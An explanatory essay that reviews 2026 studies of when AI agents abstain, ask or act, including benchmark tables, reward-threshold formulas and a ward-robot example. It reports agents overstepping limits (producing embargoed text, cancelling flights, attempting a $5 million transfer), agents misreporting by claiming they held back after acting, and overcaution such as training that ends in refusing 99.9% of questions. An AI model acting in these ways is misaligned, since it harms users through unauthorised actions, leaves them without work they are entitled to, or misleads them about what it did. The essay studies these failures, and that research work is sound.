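Language models already book flights, send emails and move money by operating other software. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents stop when they should, using 17 models and 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes the request unclear, harmful or impossible in one of them. The agent should refuse or ask a question in that task and do what the user asked in the other. In a version for the imaginary ward robot, the chart and the nurse would agree about the time of the first dose in one task and disagree in the other.

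An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0, and one that acts at random averages at most 25%. To abstain correctly, the agent must leave the disputed action undone and tell the user that it is refusing or needs an answer. Software checks the record of actions, and a language model judges the final message. The model's judgment matched that of most human annotators on 97% of 277 responses.

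| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, tied. Gemini was better at carrying out tasks, while Claude was the only model that abstained correctly more often than it acted correctly.

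Being better at the tasks didn't make agents better at holding back. If the two abilities were unrelated, an agent with the average scores would get both tasks right 0.806 × 0.591 = 48% of the time, which is close to the actual 46%. The stronger models released since this test may not hold back better. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

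Small score differences in the table mean little, because each model tried each task once and the combined score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. Nobody has measured how well people do on the same tasks.

### What agents fail to notice

The pairs cover eight reasons to stop. The scores below are averages over the 17 models.

| Reason to stop | Example | Got both right |
|---|---|---|
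| Evidence conflicts | The user says a meeting is at 2 pm and the calendar shows 3 pm | 28% |
| The request contradicts itself | The user is going to Paris on 20 April and wants a flight out of Paris that day | 33% |
| The stakes are high and the user may not have thought about them | Post the user's salary to a company chat channel | 36% |
| The wording is ambiguous | "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% |
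| A detail is missing | Send "the patient's record", without naming the patient | 51% |
| A danger emerges during the task | A tool reveals a risk that the request didn't mention | 55% |
| An essential tool fails | One step always returns an error and nothing can replace it | 56% |
| No tool can do the job | Convert a file to a format that the tools can't write | 67% |

Agents were fairly good at noticing that they lacked a tool and bad at noticing that their sources disagreed. (The Paris request isn't strictly impossible, since the user could arrive in the morning and leave at night, so a few of these tasks may be less clear-cut than intended.)

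Nearly all the rows concern facts, tools or what the user meant. The salary request comes closest to a conflict of values, but the benchmark settles that conflict in advance, so the agent has to check that the user wants to go ahead rather than weigh privacy against openness. Liu and colleagues also left out users who knowingly override a usual policy, reasoning that such users have a coherent preference and so refusing them would be overcautious. The test therefore measures how agents handle factual and practical doubt, and a model could score 100% without having to choose between values such as relief and alertness.

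Agents often continued after seeing a reason to stop. When the reason came up during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had shown it to the agent. GPT-5.4 read out a label marked "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected text. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions were contradictory. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough.

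On tasks that called for abstention, agents abstained properly in about 60% of runs. In 18% they did not act but never clearly told the user, and in 20% they went ahead with the action. In the remaining 2.6% they acted and then told the user that they had held back. That is the most dangerous failure, because the user has no reason to check for damage. On the ward, it would mean a nurse repeating a dose that the robot had already given.

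An agent should be more careful before an action it can't undo, but these agents weren't. They refused 63% of the tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 62% of those that only asked for a report. One remedy, which Liu and colleagues credit to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, is a checkpoint outside the model. It blocks an action if the instructions are incomplete, the facts are unverified or the authority is missing, then makes the agent ask, verify or hand over the task. Like the fixed rule that a nurse must approve every second dose, the checkpoint doesn't depend on the agent's own estimate of the risk.

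### Two instructions and no way to follow both

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Specifications Conflict*, used prompts whose instructions contradicted each other. One instruction might define a function as 9x − 23 and the other as 9x − 27, when the task was to find its value at x = −15. The answer is −158 under the first definition and −162 under the second, and nothing in the prompt indicated which to follow. The two instructions came in different forms, such as formal notation, plain words, a mixture of both, or a list of worked examples.

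Models almost always gave one of the two numbers, and 87% of the answers that matched either instruction followed the formal notation rather than the plain words. But the prompt had asked for a number. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues told two models that they could also answer "uncertain", and ran 13,200 trials with each.

| Forms of the two instructions | DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "uncertain" | GPT-5-nano answered "uncertain" |
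|---|---|---|
| Formal notation and the mixture | 10% | 64% |
| Plain words and the mixture | 3% | 22% |
| Plain words and formal notation | 2% | 15% |
| Plain words and examples | 7% | 2% |
| Formal notation and examples | 9% | 1% |
| The mixture and examples | 5% | 1% |
| All trials | 6% | 17% |

Both rates are low, given that "uncertain" was a sensible answer every time. GPT-5-nano's rate varied greatly, perhaps because a contradiction is obvious when two formulas appear side by side, whereas a model given a list of examples has to work out the rule behind them before it can see any conflict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results don't fit that explanation. The doubt in this experiment was about which calculation the user wanted, which is again a question of fact.

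The same research includes a medical test that paired genuine limits from US drug labels with altered ones. For example, one rule might allow a drug from age 12 and the other from age 17, and the patient would be 14. All nine models tended to follow the stricter rule, in 52% to 87% of cases. They picked the genuine limit only slightly more than half the time, so they weren't recognising the real label. A ward robot with this habit would often withhold a dose when its rules gave different minimum gaps between doses. That may be the safer mistake, but the robot should also report that its rules conflict.

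A smaller set of 31 cases used real disagreements between the American and European drug regulators. Regulators can disagree because they rely on different evidence or because they weigh risks and benefits differently. Some of these cases may therefore involve values, but the test doesn't separate them from disagreements over evidence. Naming the regulators made some models more likely to set out both positions without choosing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 4% of trials when the sources were anonymous and 24% when the prompt named them. The GPT and Llama models hardly ever did so either way.

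### How rewards set the threshold for answering

Training gives models a reason to guess or to hold back. Suppose a model earns R for a right answer, W for a wrong one and A for abstaining, and its chance of being right is p. Answering is worth pR + (1 − p)W on average, so the model should answer if

p > (A − W) / (R − W)

If a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is positive only when p is above 50%. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also shows this. The threshold depends on the rewards.

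| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Never |

The first row shows a common way to train models, which makes guessing the best policy even when the guess is unlikely to be right. The last row makes refusing at least as good as answering, even when the model is certain.

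The same formula gives the ward robot's threshold of 43% for the second dose. If an overdose is worth −60 instead of −6, the threshold rises to 60/68, or 88%. A model trained with rewards of +1, −1 and 0 would learn to act at just over 50% in both cases. If developers reward every task on one such scale, that could help explain why agents aren't more careful with actions that change something, though nobody has tested this explanation.

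A threshold also works only if the model estimates its chances of success accurately. The overconfident household agents described earlier would have passed a threshold of 50% or even 80% and carried on.

Hou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Collaborate*, use a slightly different reward. Their system answers questions about medical images and marks each answer as certain or uncertain. If it is uncertain, it consults a few other models. In training, a right answer earns 1 if the model marked it certain and α if it marked it uncertain. A wrong answer loses β if the model was certain and nothing if it was uncertain. The model should answer alone if

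p ≥ β / (1 − α + β)

When α is 0.5 and β is 1, the threshold is 67%. Increasing α to 0.9 raises the threshold to 91%, because the model then loses very little by marking a right answer as uncertain.

The formula doesn't account for how accurate the other models are. A system that was 60% sure would consult them even if they were right only 40% of the time. The earlier rule for paging a nurse avoids this problem by comparing the robot's judgement with the nurse's.

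### Training that ends in refusals or guesses

The thresholds describe what a model should do once it has learned the task. While a model is still learning, a small reward for refusing can lead it to refuse almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found this in *To Answer or to Abstain* when they trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0. When refusing also earned 0, the model refused 1.7% of questions and got 49% right. When refusing earned 0.05, it refused 99.9% and got none right.

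In theory, a reward of 0.05 for refusing should only discourage answers with less than a 5% chance of being right. But early in training, a model rarely completes a search that takes several steps, so it can get a reward more easily by refusing. It then stops searching and never improves.

The training method may make this worse. The model attempts each question several times, and the method rescales each attempt's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the spread. If four of eight attempts are refusals that earn 0.05 and the other four are wrong answers that earn 0, the rescaled rewards are +1 for the refusals and −1 for the wrong answers. They would be the same if refusing earned 0.5, so making the reward for refusing tiny gives little protection.

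Training was more stable when the model first learned from 5,000 examples of successful searching. The table shows the results for different refusal rewards, each of which is also the theoretical confidence threshold.

| Reward for refusing | Refused | Right, out of all questions | Right, out of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 55% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 49% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 34% | 47% | 71% |
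| 0.6 | 42% | 44% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 43% | 75% |

With a reward of 0.8 for abstaining, a well-calibrated model would answer only when its chance of being right was above 80%, so more than 80% of its answers should have been right. In fact 75% were, so the theory only roughly predicts what a model learns.

The effect of adding unanswerable questions was even less predictable. When they made up 30% of the training set, the model that started from scratch refused 52% of the test questions, while the one that had seen examples first refused fewer than 2%.

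Zhang and colleagues propose tying the reward for refusing to the difficulty of each question. They set the reward at 1 − p^γ, where p is how often an earlier version of the model gets the question right and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. They also adjust the reward during training if the model refuses much more or less often than expected. Without that adjustment, a γ of 1 puts the break-even point at 50% again, and a γ of 0.2 lowers it to about 25%. With γ at 0.2 and the examples first, the model refused 19% of questions. It answered 53% of all questions correctly, and 66% of those it attempted. Both accuracy figures are higher than with the fixed reward of 0.2, though the evidence comes from one fairly small model.

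Pan and colleagues also adjust for difficulty. They object that scoring +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining fixes the threshold at 50%. They propose a reward of 1 − 2p for abstaining, where p is the probability of answering correctly. But the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, so answering and abstaining are still equal at 50%. Their formula only doubles the advantage of the better choice on either side of that threshold. This may be why the gains were modest. In a single training run, their method had a better combined score for abstaining than the fixed scheme on 17 of 31 sets of questions.

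All of this research scores answers against a key, so it concerns factual doubt. A model trained this way might become better at admitting that it doesn't know when the patient had the first dose, but there is no particular reason to expect it to also become better at noticing that two good outcomes conflict.

### Giving up partway

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let a model abandon an answer at any point, so it doesn't have to decide beforehand whether to answer. While the model answers, a small network uses its internal activity to estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model stops when the estimate falls below the reward for abstaining.

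On a set of hard mathematics problems, the language model Phi-3 got 16% right when it attempted them all. When Davidov and colleagues set the rule so that the model abandoned 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the alternative methods. But at that setting it solved only about 6% of all the problems, so it gave up on more than half of those it would have solved.

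With accurate estimates, the rule never does worse on average than always finishing, but it can stop too soon. Suppose abstaining earns 0.5 and the chance of success is currently 40%, and a few more lines of work will either raise that chance to 80% or reduce it to 0, with equal probability. The rule stops now and gets 0.5. A model that continued and then decided would average 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Continuing helps for the same reason as waiting twenty minutes on the ward, because the model can still abstain after it learns more.

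### A controller that compares the next steps

An agent that uses tools can do more than answer or abstain. *Agents' Last Doubt* leaves the agent unchanged and adds a small controller that chooses whether the next step is to ask the user, search, take a reversible action or take an irreversible one.

Ordinary records don't show what would have happened if the agent had asked instead of acting. The researchers therefore paused simulated tasks at 1,036 points, copied the situation and made the agent try every permitted kind of step. After each forced step, the agent finished the task in its own way. From the 3,115 results, the controller learned to predict three things for each kind of step: the chance of success s, the burden of the interaction c and the chance of a critical error r. It picks the step with the highest

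s − λc − ηr

where the designers choose the weights λ and η. A critical error is an irreversible action that the agent takes without the authorisation it needs. Because the weights are fixed, the controller handles doubt about outcomes but can't register a conflict between those aims.

The controller improved scores on unfamiliar kinds of task by 0.058 for the smallest of three agents, and by 0.022 and 0.025 for the other two. For the two smaller agents, the margin of error included zero once the researchers accounted for similarities between tasks.

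The score improved only when the controller intervened less often. When the controller stayed in charge throughout, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the score by 0.071. The researchers then made it hand back control after it had picked the same kind of step three times in a row. With this rule, it intervened at 23% of decision points, and the score rose by 0.034. A fixed schedule of interventions might have done just as well, since the experiments couldn't separate its effect from that of the rule.

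The final controller got more tasks done, but it also made critical errors more often in every evaluation that reported them. Suppose a similar controller on the ward raised the share of patients who got suitable pain relief from 70% to 75%, but also raised the share who got an unauthorised dose from 3% to 4%. If one unauthorised dose does as much harm as ten successes do good, the net effect is 0.05 − (10 × 0.01) = −0.05 successes per patient.

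Making an agent ask a question doesn't necessarily prevent such errors. They occurred in 4.3% of runs where the researchers forced the agent to ask, and in 3.7% of runs where they forced it to take an irreversible action. These figures come from different decision points, so they don't show that asking is riskier. But the agent went back to its old behaviour after one question, and could still make the same mistake a few steps later.

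The training data was noisy too. When the researchers repeated part of the exercise three times, the best step changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

### Testing for conflicts of value

Training a model to hold back over values is harder because there are no agreed correct answers to score it against. For the dying patient's second dose, developers might score it against people's opinions. Suppose 60% of raters would give the dose, and the model gets +1 if a randomly chosen rater agrees with its choice, −1 if the rater disagrees and 0 for abstaining. Giving the dose then has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining, so the model learns to give it. Under this reward, the objections of the other 40% count as a chance of being wrong.

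A penalty of −3 for disagreement would raise the threshold to 75%, and the model would learn to abstain in this case. That might be a useful trigger for abstaining when people disagree, but it could miss conflicts within one person. Every rater might agree that a patient should have the dose, even though the patient can't decide between sleeping and being alert for a daughter's visit.

The paired design could help test this. In both tasks, the agent would know when the patient had the first dose and exactly what a second would do. In one, the patient said at bedtime that sleep mattered more than the visit, so the agent should give the dose. In the other, the patient said that both mattered and that they would choose between them if the pain came back, so the agent should wake them and ask. An agent that searched the chart again in the second task would have mistaken a conflict of values for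 a missing fact. An agent that woke the patient in both tasks would be asking needlessly in the first.

Someone would still have to justify why the agent should ask in the second task. Liu and colleagues relied on their own view of what a reasonable assistant would do. They suggest that future tests draw on real policies, such as approval procedures, privacy rules and users' own wishes about when an agent should consult them. This matters more for values than for facts, because anyone can check whether a calendar shows 2 pm or 3 pm, but whether an agent may trade a patient's alertness for relief depends on who has given it permission.
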